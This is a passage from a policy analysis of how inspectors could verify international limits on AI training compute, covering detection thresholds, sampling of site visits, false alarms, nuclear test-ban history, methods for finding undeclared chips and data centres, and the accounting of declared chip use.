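- To double the permitted size, it has to hide 10^27 FLOP, or 13%.
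- To reach ten times the permitted size, it has to hide 9×10^27 FLOP, which is more than all its chips can do in 90 days.

The violator also gains less from a small overshoot. Frontier training computation grows fivefold a year, so it takes about three weeks to grow by 10% and about five months to double. By this rough measure, inspectors who can account for all but 1.3% of State A's computing limit the benefit of cheating to a few weeks' lead. That seems tolerable unless State A does something drastic with those weeks. A government that wanted to rule out a 1% overshoot would need to account for all but 0.13%, and would probably gain little from the extra effort.

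Developers can also stretch a declared run under a ban. A university could declare a run of 9×10^23 FLOP and secretly extend it to 1.1×10^24, using only 0.003% of State A's capacity. But the resulting model would be only about 20% larger than a lawful one, and far smaller than many that anyone can already download. Under a cap, the violator's lawful starting point may be among the most capable models in the world. For the same proportional overshoot, a cap is therefore easier to verify, but the violation matters more.

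### How many sites to visit

Inspectors who can't monitor all 50 sites continuously would have to choose some to visit. If a visit to a guilty site always reveals the violation, the calculation is the same as for drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back. The IAEA uses a simple approximation to find how many items to check:

visits = number of sites × (1 − (accepted chance of a miss)^(1 ÷ number of guilty sites))

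A larger hidden run occupies more sites, so detecting it takes fewer visits. Over 90 days, a run at the ban's limit or the reporting threshold would fit in one site, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would fill six of State A's sites and part of a seventh. If one of 50 sites hosts the run, inspectors would need to visit 45 for a 90% chance of detection. If seven do, the approximation gives 15 visits, but an exact count shows that 14 are enough.

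| Hidden run in State A | Guilty sites | Visits for 20% detection | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (ban) | 1 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 10^26 FLOP (reporting rule) | 1 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 10^27 FLOP (cap) | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

The ban and the reporting rule both require 45 visits in each 90-day period, although their tolerable fractions differ a hundredfold. Once a run fits inside a single site, making it smaller doesn't reduce the chance that inspectors pick that site. A 10% overshoot of the cap also fits in one site, so checking for it would take the same number of visits.

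The smaller run does make inspectors less likely to notice anything on a visit, since under the ban they would be looking for 130 chips among 20,000. Suppose a visit to the site of a violation reveals it only half the time. Under the cap, the number of visits needed for 90% detection doubles from 14 to 28. Under the ban, visiting all 50 sites once gives only a 50% chance of detection. Reaching 90% would take about 170 visits in the quarter, and only if repeat visits to the same site were independent, which is doubtful if the staff hide things the same way each time.

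Under a ban, a violator could also use a whole site for one night instead of 130 chips for three months. An inspector who visited that site once, on a random day in the quarter, would have about a 1% chance of being there during the run. Visits under a ban are therefore useful mainly for checking records and equipment that keep evidence after the run is over. Under the cap, State A would need its seven sites for most of the quarter, so an inspector would have a good chance of arriving during the run.

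Under the cap, State A might also spread the hidden work evenly, using 13% of the chips at every site. Every site inspectors visited would then be in violation, but each would show only a modest discrepancy. The IAEA distinguishes a "gross defect", where all or most of the material in a container is missing, from partial and very small defects, and divides its sample among cruder and finer measurements to look for each type. An AI inspectorate could reasonably do the same, with quick checks at many sites and a slow, exact audit at a few.

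### False alarms

Finer measurements produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors test the accounts of all 50 sites every month, and each test has a 5% chance of flagging a site where nothing is wrong. State A would face 30 false alarms a year (50 × 12 × 0.05) even if it were honest. In any month, there would be a 92% chance of at least one.

Real violations would be hard to distinguish from false alarms. If State A cheated at one site for three months, and each monthly test had a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors could expect about three true alarms that year among the 30 false ones. They would have to follow up every alarm, and compliant companies would soon resent it.

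The IAEA generally sets a much lower false-alarm rate and gives 1% as an example. That would reduce State A's false alarms to six a year, but inspectors can only reach that rate by ignoring smaller discrepancies. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will catch a violation nine times in ten only if the violation is at least about 2.9 times the standard error (the typical size of a measurement's random mistakes). At a 1% rate, the violation must be at least 3.6 times as large as the standard error.

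This determines how precisely inspectors must measure. To test State A's whole 90-day total once with a 5% false-alarm rate, they need a standard error below 4.4% of the total under the cap, 0.44% under the reporting rule and 0.0044% under the ban. Nuclear plants offer a comparison, although accounting for chips may be more or less precise. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% when a uranium enrichment plant accounts for its material, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 4% at a scrap store. The cap would therefore require about the precision of a scrap store, and the reporting rule a precision between those of the enrichment and reprocessing plants. The ban would require about 45 times the precision of an enrichment plant.

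Accounting alone can't meet the nuclear goals everywhere either, so this does not make the ban hopeless. At a plant that reprocessed eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can show that nobody has moved material even when measurements of it aren't precise enough. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would depend heavily on this kind of evidence.

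### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument about tolerable error was partly about false alarms. Starting in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that there was also concern that a small explosion in a large cavern might not register at all. Only a visit to the site could settle a doubtful case, so the Western and Soviet sides argued about how many visits to allow each year.

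TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* lists the number of inspections each side proposed for a nuclear test ban. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send spies. In December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets would accept two or three.

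Daley argues that neither figure came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The documents mostly support this. According to the ENDC record, the American delegate told the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament that his government had proposed seven as a move towards the Soviet position. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that the Kennedy administration could not agree on how many inspections were necessary.

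Even so, the science had some influence. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complains that the Americans still related the number of inspections to the number of unidentified seismic events. That was sensible. If State A has 30 false alarms and one real one in a year, and inspectors can't tell them apart, seven visits give a 23% chance of checking the real one and three visits give 10%. Both are far below the 90% an engineer might ask for, but either might deter a government that would be badly embarrassed if caught. Inspectors who can rank their alarms would do better than chance.

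The American military had a different objection. Goodby recounts that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not let the United States legally conduct tests too small to detect. They did not want to obey a rule that the Soviet Union could break unseen. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, William Foster, who directed the American arms control agency, said the Soviets could probably hide a test of one kiloton in granite, two in limestone and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. A limit that matched what inspectors could detect would therefore have depended on the rock. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 later limited underground tests by size.

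In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, the US State Department's *Editorial Note* reports. The talks turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections and left underground testing legal. Ten years later, a speaker in the Congressional Record still said that every attempt at a total ban had failed over on-site inspection.

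Governments negotiating over AI could end up agreeing to limit only the training runs they are confident of detecting. That would mean replacing a 10^24 FLOP ban with a threshold nearer 10^26. Whether this would be a good agreement depends on how much harm the smaller runs could do.

### Whether a miss costs more under a ban

Ford argues that the smaller the permitted arsenals, the harder it is to meet the Nitze-Baker standard. The 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia had secretly kept another 16, about 1% more, the military balance would hardly have changed, but 16 warheads could be decisive in a world with no other nuclear weapons. Ford concludes that a ban on nuclear weapons would need a margin of error close to zero, unless defences could stop a small attack or the former nuclear powers could rebuild quickly.

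A similar argument applies to AI. Under a monopoly, a state that cheated successfully might overtake a cautious international laboratory, and nobody else would be close enough to catch up. Baker and colleagues say a main reason for needing verification is the fear that one-sided restraint would put a country at a strategic disadvantage. Daley allows that a large enough lead in frontier AI might be durable and decisive. Under a cap, several laboratories would already be at the limit, so a violator would have a smaller lead and more rivals able to respond.

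Fetter and Oelrich, in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, think that the danger of cheating under a total ban is easy to exaggerate. They argue that one or two hidden bombs would be of little use, because a violator would need dozens to deter reprisals and allow for losses. They put a militarily significant violation at several dozen to a hundred weapons. They also looked at about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and found none in which the weapons clearly decided the outcome. They admit that this isn't proof, since a future ban would create different conditions. More broadly, they argue that verification only has to be good enough to make the risk from cheating lower than the risk of having no treaty.

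Applied to AI, their argument is that a violator under a ban starts far behind. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use about a thousandth of the training computation of the largest model reported in 2026. To match a laboratory working at 10^27 FLOP, State A would need to hide as much computation as it would to build a forbidden model from scratch under the cap. That would take more than three years if it diverted 1% of its chips, or under eight months if it diverted 5%. On this view, the significant violation under a ban is much larger than the legal limit, so inspectors could tolerate far more than 0.013%.

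Li Bin (2014) goes further in *Zero*, arguing that a nuclear-free world would have no lawful weapons laboratories, stockpiles or military nuclear staff, so any sign of them would be evidence of a violation. States would also have no weapon designs for inspectors to steal. A small permitted arsenal would keep all these things in place and make checking harder. Missile defence, which can unsettle a balance between small arsenals, would help enforce zero because it makes a few hidden weapons less useful.

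I find Li's argument weaker for AI than for bombs. A ban on frontier training would not remove the data centres, chips or engineers, because lawful AI work needs them all. State A would still have its million chips after signing, and its companies would still have secrets to protect. Part of the argument does carry over, because under a ban nobody outside the international laboratory could claim that a very large run was lawful.

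The argument that a violator has a long way to go is stronger, but it depends on the violation becoming known. Fetter and Oelrich point out that a state can't threaten anyone with a hidden arsenal without revealing it, and they estimate that it would then have six months to two years before other countries rebuilt theirs. But a government could use a hidden AI model to write software, break into foreign networks or speed up its own AI research without revealing the model, and other countries might never learn that there was a violation to respond to.

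Under a monopoly, the international laboratory could respond, much as Ford imagines former nuclear powers quickly rebuilding their arsenals. But it would have to be less cautious, and caution is the main reason for having a monopoly. Under a cap, rival laboratories could respond at once by exceeding the limit themselves, which would probably end the agreement.

The harm from a missed violation therefore depends on how far a hidden run could get before anyone noticed, and negotiators can allow for that without changing the legal limit. A ban could stay at 10^24 FLOP while inspectors promised 90% detection only for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. In State A, the tolerable unaccounted fraction over 90 days would rise from 0.013% to 1.3%. Smaller violations would still be illegal, and inspectors would look for patterns among them. The detection threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.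 At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement a year, it would fall to 3.7×10^24 FLOP after three years, and the tolerable fraction would fall to 0.05%.

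## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

The number of uncounted chips State A would need for a forbidden run depends on how long the run can last. The earlier figures allowed 90 days, but no scheduled inspection would cut short a run at a hidden site, and a violator may be patient. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how long a secret run is worth continuing before a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. The limit is about two years under a halt like MIRI's, which slows progress in both chips and methods, and about four and a half months at today's rates of progress.

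The table adds the two-year case for State A. The power figures use Parshall's estimate that an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Rule in State A (illustrative) | Hidden chips needed in 90 days | Power | Hidden chips needed in two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (10^24 FLOP) | 130 | 0.2 MW | 16 | 0.03 MW |
| Reporting rule (10^26 FLOP) | 13,000 | 21 MW | 1,600 | 2.6 MW |
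| Cap (10^27 FLOP) | 130,000 | 210 MW | 16,000 | 26 MW |

The two-year columns matter most for the ban, because under a cap research continues and a slow secret run soon becomes outdated. A run of four and a half months would need about 85,000 chips to reach the cap. Since a cap would also slow spending on training, the number of undeclared chips to worry about is probably between 16,000 and 85,000.

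### What MIRI expects of each method

An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates eleven methods for clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100, 16 and one H100-equivalent. It gives one set of ratings for a government searching its own territory and another for foreign governments checking that search.

| Method | Search by the government itself | Check by other governments |
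|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful down to 1,000, somewhat at 100 and 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100, somewhat at 16 | Very useful down to 100, somewhat at 16 |
| Storage and compensation schemes | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very at 100 and 16 | Somewhat useful down to 16 |
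| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful down to 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful down to 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | Somewhat useful down to 10,000 | Very useful down to 10,000 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Very useful down to 100, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful down to 16 |
| Tracking through chip firmware | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 |
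| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | No rating |
| Black-market monitoring | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very at 100 and 16 | Very useful from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |

The ratings are MIRI's judgements, not test results, and "somewhat useful" means that inspectors can't rely on the method. Below 1,000 chips, MIRI no longer rates satellites or power data as useful, so inspectors are left mostly with paperwork and information from people. No method has a rating for finding a single chip.

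Other researchers rank the methods differently. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or none from the suspected country, so governments could also use them to monitor a country that never signed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, that several sites can train one model together, and that only a few companies can make the chips. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined government could evade them even if inspectors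 used them well.

The difference arises partly because MIRI's ratings cover everything from a forgotten university cluster to a state project, while Baker and colleagues have in mind a state that is trying to hide. State A's inspectors would have to deal with both kinds of case.

### Declarations and sales records

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each government has 120 days to locate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

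The appendix has a different timetable. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These dates roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. They are hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline unless owners must report the smallest clusters early and inspectors can take longer to confirm that the reports are complete. MIRI may intend this, since in the appendix it expects reports on all covered clusters by day 100.

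Declarations can cover data centres of any size, without the risk of mistaking a cold store for one, but a government with a secret project will leave that project out. Inspectors can find omissions by comparing the register with sellers' records. MIRI proposes collecting several years of sales data from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, with foreign inspectors checking samples.

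Tracking chips from the factory should work well for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect tracking to remain effective however low the threshold falls, although the theft of a few chips in transit would then matter more. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible at present because it would have to be so large and complex.

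Sampling is much harder under a ban, because even a small number of hidden chips matters. Suppose inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the sales records for State A and ask to see each chip. By the same approximation used for site visits, they would need to pick about 20 serial numbers to have a 90% chance of including at least one hidden chip if 130,000 chips are hidden, 180 if 13,000 are, and 17,600 if only 130 are.

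Checking 17,600 chips is laborious but possible. Chips missing for innocent reasons are a bigger problem. If owners have scrapped, lost or resold one chip in a thousand without recording it, a sample of 17,600 will contain about 18 such chips and two hidden ones. A sample of 20 will usually contain no chips missing for innocent reasons. Reconciliation can therefore support a cap even if the records are rather poor, but verifying a ban requires almost perfect records.

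### The chips already missing

Records of chips sold before an agreement are incomplete. MIRI's draft estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these 3.4 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

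The low end of MIRI's range is nearly 800 times the 130 chips that would break State A's ban, and about eight times the 13,000-chip threshold for the reporting rule. It is slightly below the cap's threshold of 130,000 chips, but the high end is almost eight times that threshold.

This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the million untraced chips are spread across many owners rather than gathered in one secret project, and most are probably doing ordinary work. The estimates also rely on what outsiders can learn, whereas a government could demand the sellers' records. State A has about 5% of the world's chips. If it had the same share of the untraced ones, it would have about 50,000. That is within the cap's 90-day allowance, but nearly four times the reporting rule's and almost 400 times the ban's. Over two years, 50,000 chips would be too many even for the cap.

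The stock of missing chips therefore has to shrink before an agreement can rely on chip records. MIRI suggests that governments buy up loose chips, including broken ones that someone might repair, and use sting operations against smugglers. These methods mostly help a government that wants to find the chips. If State A is behind the smuggling, foreign inspectors will depend on intelligence about the black market.

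### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's permission, and a data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller sites are harder to recognise this way. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat but can fit on 2,000 square metres. It typically has an array of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building is unusual.

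A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses packaged air-conditioning units, which are found on 43% of American commercial buildings. State A's 130 chips would need a site close to this size.

A small test supports the 10-megawatt limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. They caution that their limit rests on this single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

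Heat is harder to hide than a building's shape, so Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising. They acknowledge, though, that a builder could put a site underground or release its heat elsewhere. A data centre may also look like other hot buildings that use a lot of power. MIRI's draft suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

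The best evidence from 2026 comes from Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing at 86 sites. A research group without inspection powers can evidently find a large share of the world's biggest sites. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that also uses company announcements, news, social media and other databases, so the map doesn't show how much satellites could find alone. Most of the owners also weren't hiding their sites. A violator of an agreement wouldn't announce its sites, so satellites would become more important. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check alongside permits and company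 statements.

Images are better for finding a site than for measuring it. Epoch AI estimates power from the number and size of cooling fans, and TechSpot reports that the result can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. This error hardly matters for a large site that State A never declared. But if one of its 50 declared sites held 20,000 hidden chips alongside 20,000 declared ones, it might look much the same as a site with only the declared chips, so someone would have to go inside and count.

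All of this works less well against deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten can't fully rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Most of the range that matters for State A's cap lies between those two figures.

### Electricity data

AI chips draw a lot of power and often run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock, so steady power use alone doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect power monitoring, much like satellite imagery, to work less well for smaller sites. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. A 0.1-megawatt site would be lost among millions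 of ordinary commercial customers.

Parshall, writing four months later, is far more optimistic and argues that utilities could find even a 16-chip cluster. Such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, which makes it very hard to hide in a home. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of those have a load as steady as a chip cluster's. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

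Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility flagged homes averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts and passed the lists to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility there cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters.

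A cluster is harder to find at a site that already uses much more electricity than the cluster does. Parshall assumes that the site must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since otherwise someone would notice the increase. On that assumption, Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could host 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit them at random.

The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Parshall assumes that the grid and meter data are trustworthy. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private violator on its own territory. But if State A is the violator, it may control the utility that supplies the data. Foreign inspectors could still use satellites to look for substations and transmission lines, but this would reveal only large sites. Parshall also leaves out off-grid sites.

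### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People can reveal a site that has no visible signature. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle uncover any kind of violation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues note that hiding a site can create new witnesses, such as the specialist contractors who build it.

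An engineer who knows that a building contains secret chips may not know whether the government has declared them confidentially, and so may report them by mistake. Baker and colleagues would therefore let staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They would also let staff meet inspectors regularly in person, so that an employer couldn't easily block their reports. The MIRI draft adds asylum for informants and their families. Financial rewards may also encourage people to report. Wasil and colleagues note that American securities law entitles whistleblowers to 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and that three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds.

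The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 people, and a secret attempt to exceed the cap might need a comparable team unless AI did much of the engineering. Repairing a 130-chip cluster, by contrast, would be a small part of one technician's job. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 would need about eight. MIRI's "very useful" rating for whistleblowers at 16 chips therefore looks too generous, unless the violator has many such clusters.

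Once inspectors have a suspect address, a challenge inspection can usually show whether it contains a data centre, because racks and cooling equipment are obvious from inside. MIRI rates inspections as less effective for finding 16 chips, which could sit in an ordinary server room. The draft requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year.

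Twenty visits are useful if intelligence supplies good addresses, but twenty random visits would achieve little under a ban. Parshall estimates how many visits inspectors would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on 16-chip sites hidden inside larger American customers, they would need about 24,000 visits a year. A run at the ban's limit would need only two such sites, and by the same method inspectors would need about 90,000 visits a year.

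### Training across many small sites

In ordinary training, all the chips update a single version of the model after each batch of data. They exchange so much information that it is easiest to keep them in one building. DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues described in 2023, gives each site its own copy of the model. Each site repeatedly trains its copy for several steps, then exchanges updates with the others. This needs much less communication, so the sites can be far apart.

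In 2025, Baker and colleagues already described decentralised training as a growing success. It is less certain how well it works for the largest models. Parshall says nobody knows the precise overhead at frontier scale, and relies on a simulator by Robi Rahman. The results below are therefore predictions, and they assume 16-chip sites with ordinary connections of one gigabit a second and two years to finish training.

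| Size of run | Sites needed if splitting cost nothing | Sites needed with ample memory | Sites needed within the MIRI draft's memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 124 | 131 | 298 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,235 | 1,313 | 33,838 |

With ample memory, splitting a training run across sites adds only about 6% to the computation. The last column differs because each site must hold a complete copy of the model. The MIRI draft limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory as well as 16 H100-equivalents, which restricts the size of the model. A smaller model needs much more training to perform as well as a larger one. The memory limit has little effect at 10^25 FLOP, but at 10^27 it multiplies the number of sites needed by about 26. The draft also limits network speed to 25 gigabits a second, which Parshall expects to hinder a violator only at the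 smallest sites, such as these.

A low ban therefore loses its protection before a higher cap does. A training run just above 10^24 FLOP fits on one or two clusters that are each below the registration limit, so it barely needs distributed training. To exceed the cap using clusters below that limit, a violator would need more than a thousand sites, each with a landlord, an electricity supply and someone to repair the machines. Inspectors would then need only about 270 random visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these sites.

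Medium-sized sites are a more serious threat to the cap. In Parshall's simulation, 12 sites with 2,048 chips each could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. Each site would use 3.3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. But about 25,000 chips would still be unaccounted for in the sales records, and Parshall finds fewer than a thousand American sites that could hide such a large power load. About 77 random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12 sites. The 20 visits that MIRI's draft allows would give roughly an even chance, if governments could choose the sites at random.

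### What each rule needs

Existing methods are probably enough to verify the cap if inspectors combine them. Inspectors can find a single large site with satellites and power data, detect tens of thousands of missing chips from sales records, and cover medium-sized sites with a few dozen inspections a year. The main doubt is how many chips smugglers moved before the agreement. If the number is near a million and one government controls a large share, inspectors could miss a violation of the cap too. Governments would benefit from narrowing that estimate before they sign. The same applies to a monopoly with Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP.

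The reporting rule is a borderline case because detection depends on the size of the site. Satellites should find a 21-megawatt site that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, unless State A hides it well, but not a 2.6-megawatt site that would take two years to reach the same total. Inspectors would need chip records accurate to about 1% for the fast run and 0.2% for the slow one. They would also need unfalsified grid data or a good informant. A slow run may be tolerable, since the resulting model would probably be well behind the frontier by the time training finished.

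For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, none of the methods is reliable against a government that wants to cheat. A cooperative government could use its own meters, sales records and police to find most private violators. Foreign inspectors looking for 130 chips would need either near-perfect records of every chip ever sold to the country or an informant. Tracking chips from the factory could provide such records for new chips, so a ban would become easier to verify as older chips wore out, unless better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed faster than the older chips wore out.

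## Accounting for the use of declared chips

Suppose State A has no hidden chips, and inspectors have counted every chip at all 50 sites. They still can't tell whether State A is complying, because chips that run a model for customers during the day can train another at night.

Under a ban, inspectors have to separate training from inference and show that none of the training was large-scale. Under a cap, large-scale training is lawful, so they have to add up the computation and assign it to the right run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls these tasks inference-only verification and training verification, and considers the second arguably more technically demanding. But over 90 days, inspectors in State A could leave 13% of the computation unexplained under the cap, compared with only 0.013% under the ban.

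Both tasks rely on compute accounting, which compares what the chips could have done with what their owner says they did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, all indirect because no meter measures how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

### Chip-hours at an assumed utilisation

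The simplest method counts chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. An electricity meter on the unit that feeds each server can show when the chips are active. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would help inspectors notice if somebody bypassed the meter. Inspectors then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

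One of State A's sites has 20,000 chips, which run for a total of 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. At peak speed, each chip would do 7.2×10^18 operations an hour. If the site declares 1.555×10^26 operations and inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the formula gives 43.2 million chip-hours, so all of the site's chip-hours are accounted for.

If the site is honest but achieves only 40% efficiency, it declares 1.244×10^26 operations. Inspectors who still assume 50% can account for 34.6 million chip-hours, leaving 8.6 million unexplained. They would calculate that those remaining chip-hours could have produced 3.1×10^25 operations, or 31 times the ban's limit, so State A faces a false accusation of undeclared work.

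The opposite mistake, assuming too low a utilization rate, creates hidden capacity. If inspectors assume 40% utilization and the site achieves 50%, it can declare the same 1.244×10^26 FLOP, finish them in 34.6 million chip-hours and use the remaining chip-hours for a secret run of 3.1×10^25 FLOP. Across all 50 sites, State A could hide 1.6×10^27 FLOP, more than a complete run at the cap.

The share of capacity that State A can hide this way is:

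hidden share = 1 − (assumed utilisation ÷ true utilisation)

If the true figure is 50%, the inspectors' estimate can't be lower than 43.6% under the cap, 49.4% under the reporting rule, or 49.994% under the ban. No real data centre is that predictable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. That variation alone could use up all the allowed error under the reporting rule, and it is about a hundred times the allowed error under the ban.

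Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors assume the best utilisation that similar clusters have achieved. Honest but inefficient operators would then look guilty, so inspectors could help them improve, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save on power. This seems workable for training, where about 50% utilisation is already common. It works less well for inference, because an operator may accept low utilisation to answer customers quickly. If inspectors assumed 50% for an honest chat service running at 10%, four-fifths of its chip-hours would be unexplained, so inspectors would need a separate figure for each kind of work.

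### Operations inferred from power

Another method estimates the operations themselves from the electricity the chips draw:

total operations = power draw × operations per unit of energy, added up over the period

Inspectors compare the total with the declared work, after one correction:

operations accounted for = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

During training, laboratories often recalculate intermediate results when fetching them from memory would be slower. The chips use energy on these repeated calculations, but the usual count of a training run's size leaves them out, so the correction is needed. Hardware utilisation includes the repeated calculations that model utilisation excludes. The two measures are normally equal for inference, which makes the method easier to apply there.

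Suppose State A declares a run of 6×10^26 FLOP, but recalculation adds a quarter, so its chips perform 7.5×10^26 operations. Inspectors who make no allowance for recalculation will find 1.5×10^26 unexplained operations, enough to suggest an unreported run. If they accept State A's claim that recalculation adds a quarter, but State A does none, it can hide 1.5×10^26 operations of other work. An agreement could limit how much recalculation a laboratory may claim, though banning it altogether would make training considerably less efficient.

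The number of operations per unit of energy isn't fixed either. When an operator raises a chip's clock speed, operations per second rise in proportion, but power rises faster. Temperature, wear, number format and memory traffic also affect the ratio. If inspectors got this ratio wrong by 10% across State A, they would misjudge its 90-day total by 7.8×10^26 operations, which is below the cap but 780 times the ban's limit.

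An owner could also cheat because one power reading may fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can then show inspectors 100 units of each job and hide the other 100. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors accept a declaration only if the declared work uses the hardware efficiently, which honest operators should want to do anyway.

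Power readings are more useful when combined with other checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites recent work by Kimpson and two colleagues in which power data put a much tighter limit on hidden computation once the verifier could re-run the declared work.

### Matching physical signatures

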